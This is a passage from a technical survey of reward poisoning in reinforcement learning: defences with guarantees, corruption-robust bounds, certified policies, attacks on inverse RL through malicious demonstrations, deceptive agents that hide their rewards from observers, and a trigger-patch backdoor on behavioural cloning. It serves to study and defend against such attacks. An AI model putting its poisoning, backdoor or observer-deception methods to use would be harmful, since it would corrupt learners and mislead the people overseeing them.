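The largest-change measure causes trouble because an attacker who must change one reward by x can change all the others by up to x without increasing the measured size of the attack. For example, suppose the defender sees rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a margin of 1. The true rewards could have been 1 − x, x, −x and −x for any positive x, or the same with the good action in third or fourth place. Any mixture the learner chooses gives at least one of the last three actions less than half the probability. If that action is the good one, the learner's score falls without limit as x grows.

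For finite p, the learner has a simple fallback, which is to avoid the target policy's action in every state and choose the best of the remaining policies. That policy's true score is at least its poisoned score, because a smallest attack never raises the reward of an action outside the target policy, which would enlarge the attack and help a competing policy. The fallback guarantees a true score of at least 0.75 in the two-action example and 7 in the seven-action one.

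If the attack changed anything, the smallest gap between the target policy and any neighbour under the poisoned rewards equals the attacker's margin, so the defender can calculate the margin from those rewards. But the defender cannot tell whether an attack took place, so it has to pick a threshold, $\epsilon_D$, and treat the rewards as poisoned if the smallest gap is no larger than that. If the threshold is at or above the attacker's margin, the defence policy is the same as if the defender had known the margin. If it is lower, the learner adopts the target policy and has no protection.

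A high threshold reduces the learner's reward when nobody has attacked. If the true rewards were 0.75 and 0.85, the equal mixture would lose 0.05. With no upper limit on the threshold, a learner whose true rewards were 0 and 10 would still mix the two actions equally and average 5 instead of 10.

### Experiments

The first test used the chain of four states from the earlier attack experiments, with an attack margin of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.2. The table gives each policy's score:

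| Policy | True rewards | Poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Target policy | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence policy | 0.03 | 0.03 |

(The target policy's two scores are in the order given in the paper's table. The caption swaps them, but the target must be the best policy under the poisoned rewards.) The defence recovers a little over half of the score lost to the attack. Its policy matches the target policy in three states and departs from it 94% of the time in the fourth.

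Banihashem and colleagues also tested a navigation task with nine states and a grid of 18 cells. In the navigation task, the target policy scores −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. In the grid, they score −1.75 and −0.70. In both, the defence clearly beat the target policy whenever the threshold was at least as high as the attacker's margin. The computation is fast on small tasks, taking 1.83 seconds for a chain of 100 states.

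Noise is a bigger problem, mainly when it enters after the attack. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards before the attack, the defence still worked well, because the attacker's calculation restored the exact ties. Noise added afterwards broke the ties, so the defender missed some of the near-tied actions. Raising the tolerance for counting gaps as ties from 0.0001 to 0.1 helped with noisy rewards but wrongly included some actions when there was no noise. The defence beat the undefended learner at every noise level they tried. However, a learner that estimates rewards from samples always has some noise of the kind that breaks ties, and the paper offers no systematic way to set the tolerance.

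### Attackers who do not play along

An attacker who knows the threshold can defeat the defence by choosing a margin just above it. In the two-action example with a threshold of 0.2, a margin of 0.21 raises the Euclidean size of the attack from 0.35 to 0.43. The gap is then too wide to look suspicious, so the learner takes the second action and earns 0.6. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that the attacker has to weigh the benefit against the need for a larger attack.

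The defender can do worse still if the attacker does not try to keep the attack small. Add a third action with a true reward of 0.2 to the example. The attacker lowers the first reward to 0.5, raises the target's to 0.85 as before, and raises the third to 0.75 as a decoy. The defender finds that only the third action is nearly tied with the target, mixes the two equally and computes a floor of 0.8. It actually earns 0.4, less than the 0.6 it would have earned with no defence. This attack has a Euclidean size of 0.78, a little over twice that of the smallest one. The guarantee does not cover it, and an attacker who cares more about damage than stealth might well use it.

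McMahan and colleagues object that nearly every proposed defence counters one known attack, so attackers can design another. They count this defence as one of only two approaches with provable guarantees, but note that its proofs apply only to reward poisoning against a planner.

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies an attacker who adapts over T rounds, each with new true rewards. In every round the attacker picks a margin, and the defender guesses that margin from a finite list of D values. The attacker has no budget limit. After each round it sees the defender's guess, the probabilities used to choose that guess, and the defender's policy, while the defender sees only its policy's true score.

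The defender treats each guess as an action in a bandit problem. The Exp3 algorithm gives every guess a weight, picks guesses at random in a way that favours higher weights, and raises the weight of guesses that led to high scores. Over T rounds with D guesses, the total shortfall against the best single guess in hindsight is at most on the order of √(T·D·ln D). With 20 guesses and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, that is about 770, or 0.08 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. Nika and colleagues prove that if an adversary chooses the true rewards, no defence can make the shortfall grow more slowly than √T, even if the defender sees those rewards after each round. If the true rewards instead come at random from a fixed distribution, and the defender also sees the attacker's probabilities after each round, a second algorithm reduces the growth to log T against an attacker who uses a fixed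 margin, and to between T^{1/4} and T^{1/3} against several kinds of learning attacker.

They also show that a defender's shortfall can grow in proportion to T if it ignores the poisoned rewards and learns only from past true rewards, or if it uses the poisoned rewards without knowing which of two attack methods produced them. On the nine-state navigation task, Exp3 applied directly to all 512 deterministic policies began to improve only late in the 10,000 rounds, while Exp3 applied to the 20 guesses converged much faster. A defender that always guessed 0.5 never caught up. They didn't try the direct method on the 18-cell grid, which has about 69 billion policies.

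The setting still favors the defender. The attacker can vary its margin but always makes the smallest change that achieves it, so a decoy attack falls outside the model. The defender also learns its true score after every round, which requires a channel the attacker cannot tamper with.

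## Guarantees when only a limited amount of reward data is corrupted

The defence by Banihashem and colleagues relies on the attacker making the smallest change that achieves their aim. Another family of defences assumes only that the attacker can corrupt a limited amount of the feedback, whatever their aim or method. The guaranteed limit on the learner's loss then grows gradually with that amount.

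### Two ways to count corruption

For online learners, the usual measure is the total corruption C. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) bounds how far the attacker shifts any policy's expected reward in each round (one episode, if the task has several steps) and adds these bounds up over all T rounds. An attacker who shifts rewards by 0.1 in 1,000 rounds and one who shifts them by 1 in 100 rounds both have C = 100. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) uses a coarser measure, where C is the number of episodes the attacker corrupts.

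For a fixed dataset, the usual measure of corruption is ε, the share of records that are corrupted (earlier sections used ε for the attacker's margin). In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the attacker inspects all N records and replaces any εN of them with invented ones. A wildly wrong reward counts the same toward this limit as a slightly wrong one.

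### Why some extra loss is unavoidable

Corruption-robust regret is ordinary regret measured in true rewards, although the learner sees only the altered ones. Corruption adds a term at least proportional to C to the usual √T regret. Suppose one of two actions earns 0.6 and the other 0.5, and the learner doesn't know which is which. With C = 100, an attacker can make both appear to earn 0.5 for 1,000 rounds. The learner can't tell them apart during those rounds, so in at least one of the two cases it takes the worse action at least half the time and loses at least 500 × 0.1 = 50, or C/2.

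Learners not designed to handle corruption can lose much more than this. They explore early and seldom return to actions that looked bad, so an attacker who corrupts only the first episodes can do permanent damage.

### Spreading the risk over several learners

Lykouris and colleagues run about log T learners side by side, and learner ℓ keeps the data from roughly one episode in 2^ℓ. If the attacker corrupts eight episodes, about one of them should end up in the third learner's data, and slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to account for it. Learners that keep more episodes learn faster but are easier to mislead, so each may choose only among actions that the learners that keep fewer episodes have not ruled out.

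This design came from bandits and is harder to apply to tasks with several steps. The learners' policies lead to different states, so a cautious learner might never visit the states where a faster one needs supervision. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more cautious learner partway through an episode.

The resulting regret bound multiplies √T by C. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) gave the first bound that adds the two instead, but it still contains C², and Lykouris and colleagues point out that the method is computationally inefficient. Wei and colleagues reached √T + C for tasks with finitely many states and actions, without knowing C in advance.

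The method runs several copies of a base algorithm that has to be told how much corruption to expect. Copy i assumes that the amount of corruption, C, is at most 2^i. In each round, the method picks one copy at random to act, and it picks a copy that assumes twice as much corruption half as often. That copy then encounters about half as much corruption, which offsets its larger assumption, so its caution does little harm to performance. After every round, the method compares the copies' total rewards, scaled up to allow for how often each has acted. If a copy falls behind a more cautious one by more than its guarantee allows, its assumption about C must be wrong. The method then drops the least cautious copy and restarts.

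The table reads these bounds for a million episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1. It gives the average loss per episode, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the task:

| Regret bound | C = 10 | C = 500 | C = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² (Lykouris and colleagues) | 0.011 | 0.75 | no guarantee |
| √T + C² (Chen and colleagues) | 0.0011 | 0.25 | no guarantee |
| √((1 + C)T) (Wei and colleagues, fast method for linear MDPs) | 0.0033 | 0.022 | 0.14 |
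| √T + C (Wei and colleagues, finite tasks) | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.021 |

However, the last bound depends heavily on the size of the task. With S states and A actions, it is closer to √(SAT) + S²A + SA·C, before factors for episode length. For 100 states, 4 actions and C = 500, that is 20,000 + 40,000 + 200,000, or 0.26 per episode instead of 0.0015.

### Giving unusual records less weight

When a learner generalises across states by regression, a false reward for a rare situation can move its estimate a long way, because there are few honest rewards to dilute it. Wei and colleagues show that simple extensions of standard algorithms, including LSVI-UCB, can suffer a regret of order √(CT) even if the attacker corrupts only C rounds.

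Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, therefore give each record less weight the less it resembles earlier ones. They extended this idea from linear models to general function classes, and obtained a regret for contextual bandits of about

$$\sqrt{T\,D\,\ln M} + C\,D$$

D is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a function's values at the earlier inputs never determine its value at the next. For linear functions it grows in proportion to the number of features. M is the number of functions needed to approximate every function the learner considers. The method is fast whenever the weighted regression is fast.

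Ye and colleagues also count corruption differently. Their attacker acts after seeing the learner's action, and C includes only the change to that action's reward. The attacks on online learners described earlier work this way. By this count, C is at most 200 over 10,000 steps for the attack in the earlier one-step example. By Wei and colleagues' count, the same attack adds 0.8 to C at every step, because the change to the rival action's reward counts whether or not the learner tries that action. C is then 8,000, and a bound of √T + C guarantees very little.

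As Ye and colleagues count corruption, C is at most 200 and the bound is useful, but the learner has to know C beforehand. No learner could achieve √T + C against this attacker without knowing C, because its regret on honest rewards would be about √T, and in an attackable task an attacker can mislead any learner with that regret using total changes of about √T. So the guarantees don't contradict the attacks. A learner given a larger C tries the rival more often, and the attacker has to corrupt the reward each time.

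Work from 2026 has tightened some of these bounds. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) achieves regret of d√T + dC for linear bandits with d features, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The attacker sees each action and its honest reward before corrupting the reward, and the honest rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. The learner must again know C. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers contextual bandits with up to C corrupted rounds, but its bound still multiplies C by T under a square root.

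*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a regret bound of the form U + √(UC), where U depends on the size of the task and is larger when the best actions are only slightly better than the rest. This bound may not beat the unavoidable loss of order C, though it appears to. Wei and colleagues note that an earlier bound of the same form used a different definition of regret, and that under their own definition the earlier bound includes the full C.

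*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tests the practical benefit in a simulation where a learner made 20,000 choices under limited resources. The attacker corrupted up to 1,000 of them, lowering the best action's reward by 0.2 and overstating its use of resources. Without corruption, all the methods lost about 0.76% relative to the benchmark. With 1,000 corrupted choices, the robust method lost 1.33% and the ordinary one lost 2.01%. This was a mild test because the attacker spread the changes out instead of adapting them to the learner.

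### The error floor in a fixed dataset

Unlike an online learner, a learner with a fixed dataset can't try a doubtful action again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this leaves an error of order dHε no matter how much data there is, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps per episode.

The argument is easiest to see in a table with 100 state-action pairs (d = 100). At least one pair has no more than 1% of the records. If ε is 0.2%, the attacker can falsify a fifth of that pair's records and raise its average reward by 0.2. If the pair then appears to earn 0.1 more than an alternative, either the data are clean and it is better by 0.1, or they are corrupted and it is worse by 0.1. Whichever case the learner assumes, it loses 0.1 per step if the other is true. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of records the attacker can falsify grows in proportion.

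Zhang and colleagues then give an algorithm that comes close to this limit in some respects. It builds on least-squares value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it fits a linear function to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. They replace the ordinary regression with a robust one, whose error stays bounded when a share ε of its data is arbitrary. If the data cover the whole task, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about

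$$\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma+H)^2H^3\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi^2N}} \;+\; \frac{(\sigma+H)H^2}{\xi}\,\varepsilon$$

σ measures the noise in the rewards, and poly(d) is some power of d. The coverage ξ measures how well the data represent the least-covered direction among the features. In the tabular case, it is the share of records for the rarest state-action pair, so it can't exceed 1/d. The first term vanishes as the number of records N grows, leaving the second as the floor.

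With 10 steps, 100 features, σ = 1 and the best possible coverage, 0.01, corrupting one record in 10,000 gives the guarantee an error floor of 11, ignoring constants. That is more than the 10 that any policy can earn. The lower limit, dHε, is 0.1. The floor and the lower limit depend on d and ε in the same way but differ by a factor of about H², so for long tasks the theory leaves the actual damage very uncertain.

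Real datasets rarely cover everything. When coverage is incomplete, the algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of poorly covered actions, and it competes with any policy that the data do cover. But its error floor shrinks only in proportion to √ε, so cutting corruption to a hundredth cuts the floor to a tenth. The learner must also know ε, or an upper limit on it, to set the penalty.

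Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement. Suppose 1% of the records concern action A, with an average reward of 1, and the rest concern action B, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better, and any algorithm that learns well from clean data must choose it. But an attacker who can corrupt 1% of the records could have produced the same dataset when A really earns 0. The algorithm would still choose A, and would earn 0.5 less than if it had chosen B.

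Uncertainty weighting also works on fixed datasets. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that in linear MDPs it limits the error due to corruption to the order of Cd/n, where n is the number of episodes and C the total corruption. The data need to cover only the best policy, but the learner has to know C. If C grows in proportion to n, this bound again does not shrink as n grows. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) apply the corrupted-share model to human comparisons. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a small vetted set to weight each demonstration.

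### Certifying one trained policy

These bounds leave out constants, so they give no usable number for a particular system, but a certificate does. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) obtains one by dividing the training trajectories into, say, 50 parts, training a separate policy on each, and letting the policies vote on every action. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, so tampering with one doesn't change which parts the others go to.

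Adding or removing a trajectory can therefore change at most one policy, and replacing one counts as two changes. If 40 policies vote to brake and 10 to accelerate, 14 changes can at worst turn the vote into 26 to 24. The certificate for that state is that no set of up to 14 changes would alter the action. Likewise, if the dataset has already been poisoned by up to 14 changes, the clean one would have led to the same action. Braking may still be the wrong action, since policies can also learn bad actions from clean data.

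The table gives the average number of changes that the vote withstood, for policies trained with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, along with the scores with and without the defence:

| Task | Changes withstood, 30 parts | Changes withstood, 50 parts | Score, 50 parts | Score, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a road) | 9.9 | 16.8 | 10.95 | 12.00 |
| Breakout (bouncing a ball) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 60.25 | 97.60 |
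| Highway (simulated driving) | 4.4 | 7.2 | 29.05 | 28.90 |

The Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, and the vote at any state could withstand corruption of at most about 0.02% of them. This limit depends on the number of policies, because even a unanimous vote of 50 fails once the attacker controls 25, however large the dataset. Splitting the data into more parts raises the limit but leaves each policy with less data.

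Wu and colleagues also certify a minimum total reward by following every trajectory that a poisoned policy could take. The method needs an environment without randomness, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially, so they certified only the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed these restrictions with differential privacy, a technique for hiding individuals in a dataset. Training adds random noise, calibrated so that changing a few records barely alters the probability of any outcome. If J is the expected return after training on clean data, b the highest possible return and δ a small probability, the expected return after poisoning is at least

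$$e^{-\eta}\,(J - b\,\delta)$$

η grows with the number of changes and shrinks as noise increases. At η = 0.69, the certificate guarantees about half the clean return.

On Freeway, Liu and colleagues certify that performance drops by less than half with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, and they give 0.008% as the figure for COPA. The comparison is misleading because their Freeway dataset had only 976 trajectories. COPA's 0.008% would be less than one trajectory of that dataset, so it must refer to the original dataset of 121,892. In absolute terms, Liu and colleagues' method tolerates about 70 poisoned trajectories and COPA about 10. That is still a real improvement, especially as Liu and colleagues' certificate covers whole games.

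The improvement for single actions depends on the game. At similar scores, the average number of poisoned trajectories a DQN policy withstood rose from 10.1 to 58.7 on Freeway, but only from 6.6 to 7.6 on Breakout. On Breakout, more noise gave larger certificates but lowered the score to 268, from 385 without noise.

### Harm that fits within the bound

A limit on average loss doesn't rule out any particular behaviour. For example, a learner could behave disastrously in a situation that arises once in 1,000 episodes and lose the entire reward each time, and its regret over a million episodes would be only 1,000, which is less than the 1,500 in the table of bounds. With a fixed dataset, the attacker's budget also has the most effect in rare situations, as the proof of the error floor shows. If the attacker's target policy earns nearly as much reward as the best one but does harm that the reward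 doesn't measure, the regret may be close to zero.

The certificates for single actions come closer to ruling out a behaviour the attacker has chosen, but only in the states that are checked. This matters for backdoor attacks such as the one by Rathbun and colleagues, because a guarantee about average reward when the planted pattern is absent could hold even if the attack succeeded every time.

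## Misleading a learner that infers rewards from demonstrations

When a learner works from demonstrations, an attacker can contribute misleading ones, and the learner will infer a false reward from them. The attacker cannot alter rewards because the learner receives none.

### How maximum-entropy IRL averages its demonstrators

The most widely used rule for choosing among the rewards that fit a set of demonstrations is maximum entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. It models a demonstrator who usually takes good trajectories and occasionally bad ones. In its simplest form, a trajectory τ has probability

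$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\,w^\top \phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}$$

where φ(τ) lists the totals of the features along the trajectory, w holds the reward weights, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all the models whose average feature counts match the demonstrations, this one is the most random, which gives the method its name.

The learner searches for the reward weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It follows a gradient equal to the demonstrators' average feature counts minus those of its current policy, so the weight on a feature goes up when the demonstrators collect more of it than the policy does. Learning stops when the two averages are equal.

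Suppose a robot can go round a lawn or straight across it, over five cells of grass, and grass is the only feature. If 10% of the demonstrations cross, they cover an average of 0.5 cells of grass. The learner reproduces this average with a weight of −0.44 per cell, because crossing then has a total reward of −2.2 and a probability of 10%. Suppose an attacker then supplies 10% of a new dataset and always crosses, while the honest demonstrators behave as before. The share of crossings rises to 19%, the average to 0.95 cells and the weight to −0.29, so the robot crosses almost twice as often. The average counts every demonstration equally, however unusual it is.

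### Demonstrators who misrepresent what they want

People who mean no harm may still have reason to exaggerate. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that runs maximum-entropy IRL on pooled demonstrations from several people and acts on the inferred reward. Each person cares about the reward they collect while demonstrating and about what the robot does afterwards.

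With two people and one trajectory each, the robot aims for the midpoint of their feature counts. If the first person collects 4 units of a feature and the second wants the robot to collect 10, the second should demonstrate 16. In general the second person's target is twice their preferred feature counts μ, minus the first person's counts φ(ξ₁). Reaching the target may mean giving up reward during the demonstration, so Fickinger and colleagues balance the two in a quadratic program:

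$$\max_{\rho}\ \sum_{s,a,t}\gamma^t\rho_t(s,a)\,w^\top\phi(s)\;-\;\lambda\,\Big\|\sum_{s,a,t}\rho_t(s,a)\,\phi(s)-\big(2\mu-\phi(\xi_1)\big)\Big\|^2$$

Here $\rho_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the second person is in state s and takes action a at step t, and w denotes that person's true weights. The first term is the reward from demonstrating, and λ sets how much the robot's later behaviour matters.

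They solved this program on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 steps. The second person's weights on the features were always 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person valued only the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person valued only the third feature, which is worth nothing to the second, the program found a trajectory that was better for the second person than the honest one. The difference is likely because the two people largely agreed in the first case, so the second had little to correct. The test favoured manipulation, since the second person supplied half of the data and knew the other half.

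Voting has the same problem. If each person demonstrates by picking one option and the robot then picks for everyone, the demonstrations are votes. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that almost every voting system sometimes rewards insincere votes. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to robots. They call a method straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When people care little about the reward from demonstrating, the only straightforward methods that don't use chance are those with two possible outcomes and those in which one person decides. A better IRL algorithm can't remove the incentive to mislead, because the theorem covers any way of turning demonstrations into a policy.

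The theorem doesn't apply when demonstrations matter enough to the people giving them. Fickinger and colleagues study a bandit task in which people take turns to operate the robot and keep the reward from each choice, after which the robot makes one choice for everyone. Suppose someone's favourite option is worth 0.5 to them and the next best 0.4. If they pick something else in 5 of their 50 turns, they lose at least 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is the most they could gain from the robot's choice. With more turns, misleading the robot a tenth of the time leaves them worse off than honesty. But if the robot went on to make a thousand choices, it would take about a thousand times as many turns to make misleading it this often unprofitable. Losing reward also doesn't deter a saboteur who places no value on the reward from demonstrating.

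### Demonstrators who want the learner to fail

*Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025), a master's thesis, studies an attacker who supplies a share δ of the demonstrations and knows the transitions, the true reward weights w\* and the expert's behaviour. To avoid detection, the attacker keeps the average feature counts of the malicious demonstrations, $\mu_A$, within a Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, $\mu_E$. Within that limit, the attacker follows the policy with the lowest true reward. Finding this policy is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and one quadratic constraint, which standard software can solve.

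The attacker doesn't need to simulate the learner at all. Maximum-entropy IRL reproduces the average feature counts of the mixed data, so the learned policy's true value is a weighted average too:

$$V_{\text{learned}} = (1-\delta)\,V_E + \delta\,V_A$$

Alipanah uses this to prove that the most damaging demonstrations are the worst ones the distance limit allows. The same formula shows that the average moves by at most δε, which limits the damage to at most δε‖w\*‖, where ‖w\*‖ is the Euclidean length of the true weight vector.

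Alipanah tested the attack on two grids with 1,000 demonstrations in each dataset. In CliffWorld, the agent has 10 steps, and rewards are 10 for the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 per step. In Four Rooms, it has 50 steps, and rewards are 1 for the goal, −3 for a hazard and −1 per step. Alipanah used IRL to infer a reward from the mixed data, trained a new policy on that reward, and scored the policy with the true reward. For comparison, Alipanah also replaced the malicious policy with a random one under the same distance limit.

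In CliffWorld, making 10% of the demonstrations malicious did about as much damage as making 50% of them random. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), a conference poster, puts the loss from that 10% at about 10 points. Elsewhere the thesis says that malicious demonstrations did up to three times as much damage as the same share of random ones, a smaller advantage than the first comparison suggests. Random demonstrations also stopped getting more harmful as the distance limit loosened, because a random policy doesn't use the extra freedom to steer toward bad states.

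A malicious share of 10% lowers the return by 10 points only when the distance limit is loose. The table gives the approximate lowest return in each of Alipanah's charts, on that chart's scale. The charts cover malicious shares up to 100%. Clean data gave a return of roughly 16 in CliffWorld and 0 in Four Rooms.

| Allowed distance ε | CliffWorld | Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 2.5 | −25 | −8 |
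| 5 | −60 | −14 |
| 10 | −80 | −25 |
| 30 | not tested | −80 |

In CliffWorld, a learner whose data all comes from the attacker loses about 16 points per unit of distance, until the loss levels off near the maximum possible in 10 steps. If the loss is proportional to the malicious share, as the formula predicts, the learner loses only about 1.6 points with a 10% share and ε = 1. The 10-point loss requires malicious demonstrations that look very different from the expert's. Alipanah and Pant likewise found that malicious demonstrations did much less damage when they closely matched the expert's features, even if they made up a large share of the data.

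In Four Rooms, the loss rises by about 3 points per unit of distance throughout, and the charts don't show a threshold. At the loosest limit, a 10% share causes a loss of about 8 points, not far below CliffWorld's 10. Alipanah nevertheless concludes that Four Rooms is robust except at the highest shares and distances. The damage looks confined to those extremes on a heat map whose colours have to cover losses of up to 80.

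Alipanah attributes the difference between the grids to Four Rooms' larger state space, longer trajectories and milder penalties. The bound suggests that the penalties matter a lot, since CliffWorld's larger rewards increase ‖w\*‖ and therefore the reward that can be lost per unit of movement in feature counts. The distance limits are also hard to compare because feature counts add up over a trajectory, so a limit of 10 is much looser for a 10-step trajectory than for a 50-step one.

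The limit applies to the average of the malicious demonstrations, so a few can be obviously bad if the rest are good. Alipanah made a preliminary attempt to detect them with a neural network that compresses each trajectory into a short list of numbers, without information about who produced it. Expert and malicious trajectories formed separate clusters in Four Rooms but overlapped in CliffWorld, where detection matters more. The learner could instead replace the plain average with a robust estimator.

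### When a small shift changes the reward a lot

The loss bound applies to a policy that reproduces the average feature counts in the environment where people demonstrated. It doesn't limit the change in the reward itself, which can be much larger.

The size of that change depends on how common the behaviour already was. In the lawn example, raising the share of demonstrations that cross from 50% to 51% changes the inferred reward for crossing by 0.04. Raising it from 0.1% to 1.1% reduces the inferred penalty from 6.9 to 4.5, a change 60 times as large. If nobody crosses, no finite penalty fits the data, but a single crossing makes the inferred penalty finite. So an attacker has the most influence over behaviour that honest demonstrators almost never show, which often includes the most dangerous behaviour.

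On the original lawn, lowering the inferred penalty from 6.9 to 4.5 does little harm, because the robot still crosses only about 1% of the time. But people infer a reward instead of just copying the behaviour partly so they can use it elsewhere. If the robot moves to a garden where the way round gives 5 less reward than the direct route, before counting the grass penalty, a reward-maximising planner will stay off the grass with a penalty of 6.9 but cross it with a penalty of 4.5.

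A planner that maximises the inferred reward can also change its route abruptly on the original lawn. Suppose 51% of honest demonstrations go round and an attacker who always crosses supplies 5% of the data. The share of all demonstrations that go round drops to 48%, and the planner switches from never crossing to always crossing. This does little harm if the honest demonstrators split almost evenly because the routes were about equally good. It does more harm if those who crossed did so by mistake, for instance because the controls were hard to use.

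Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine the general question of how far the inferred reward can be wrong when people don't behave quite as the learner assumes. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small difference in behaviour can produce a very large error in the reward. They also prove a reassuring result. If θ\* are the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, then

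$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where the KL divergence on the right measures how much the true behaviour π\* differs from the assumed behaviour π̃. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the parameters move away from their best values. In the lawn example, this sharpness is p(1 − p) for a crossing probability p, if the parameter is the total reward for crossing. It is 0.25 at an even split but only 0.001 when one demonstration in a thousand crosses, so the guarantee is weakest for rare behaviour.

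Hong and colleagues consider the first result unlikely to matter in practice, because it requires a bias at exactly the recorded actions. In gridworlds and a moon-landing game, including a test with human demonstrations, they found that small errors in the model of the demonstrator caused only small errors in the reward. This is good evidence about ordinary human quirks, but much weaker evidence about a malicious demonstrator, who chooses which actions to record.

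Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to measuring the error in an inferred reward by Euclidean distance. Two rewards can be very close by this measure and rank policies in opposite orders, or very far apart when one is a positive multiple of the other. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically, and conclude that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

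### Demonstrators who hide what they want

Someone under observation may want IRL to fail. Forest rangers, for example, don't want poachers to work out from their patrols where the animals are. Making patrols as random as the job allows does not prevent this if the poachers use maximum-entropy IRL, as *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proves. The most random policy that still earns a required minimum reward is the kind of policy the method assumes, so an observer with enough data recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. In the lawn example, a robot that crosses the grass 30% of the time instead of 10% reduces the inferred penalty from 0.44 to 0.17 per cell, but the observer still infers that grass is bad. In the paper's tests, ten trajectories were enough for an observer to infer a reward whose best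 policy was nearly optimal for the true one.

Chirra and colleagues propose visiting misleading places instead. Their agent earns the required minimum reward and otherwise follows an "anti-reward" that draws it to states a good policy would avoid. They report that this beats earlier methods, but the advantage over one that adds noise to Q-learning is small. The correlation between the true and inferred rewards in Four Rooms was 0.03 with their method and 0.09 with the noise method. In randomly generated tasks, it was 0.30 and 0.31. A second version of the anti-reward did worse than the noise method in all three environments compared. The clearer benefit is that the user can set the minimum reward directly. Observers who suspected deception and tried to separate real targets from decoys did worse than those who ran ordinary IRL.

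Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) named this kind of countermeasure in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, although the secret they protect is a budget rather than a reward. In their example, a hostile target observes a radar and sends it interference, and the radar responds with the waveform that gives the clearest signal within its power budget. The target can test which budgets fit a series of these responses. To hide its budget, the radar departs from it by the smallest amount that makes the true budget fit worse by a chosen fraction. In a simulation with 100 rounds, small departures considerably degraded the target's estimate, and hiding the budget more thoroughly required larger ones. The paper leaves open what happens when the target knows that the radar is hiding something.

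These methods are meant to produce different false beliefs. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of deception, which lead an IRL observer to infer any wrong reward, to infer one particular wrong reward, or to be uncertain between two objectives. The second kind has the same aim as poisoning with a target policy. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer that learns.

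### Copying actions without inferring a reward

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded situation and action as a labelled example and trains a network to predict the action, without inferring a reward. An attacker doesn't have to shift the learner's average behaviour, because the network can learn a separate response to a planted pattern.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, showed this in a simulated car race with camera images and five possible actions. They added a red patch of 3 by 3 pixels to 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, and left every recorded action unchanged. The poisoned policies drove as well as clean ones, averaging a score of 839 against 841. When the patch appeared, they accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for clean policies. With a less conspicuous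 patch of random noise, they accelerated 80% of the time. The driving in the poisoned data is still the expert's own, so a limit on feature counts like Alipanah's would not necessarily exclude it.

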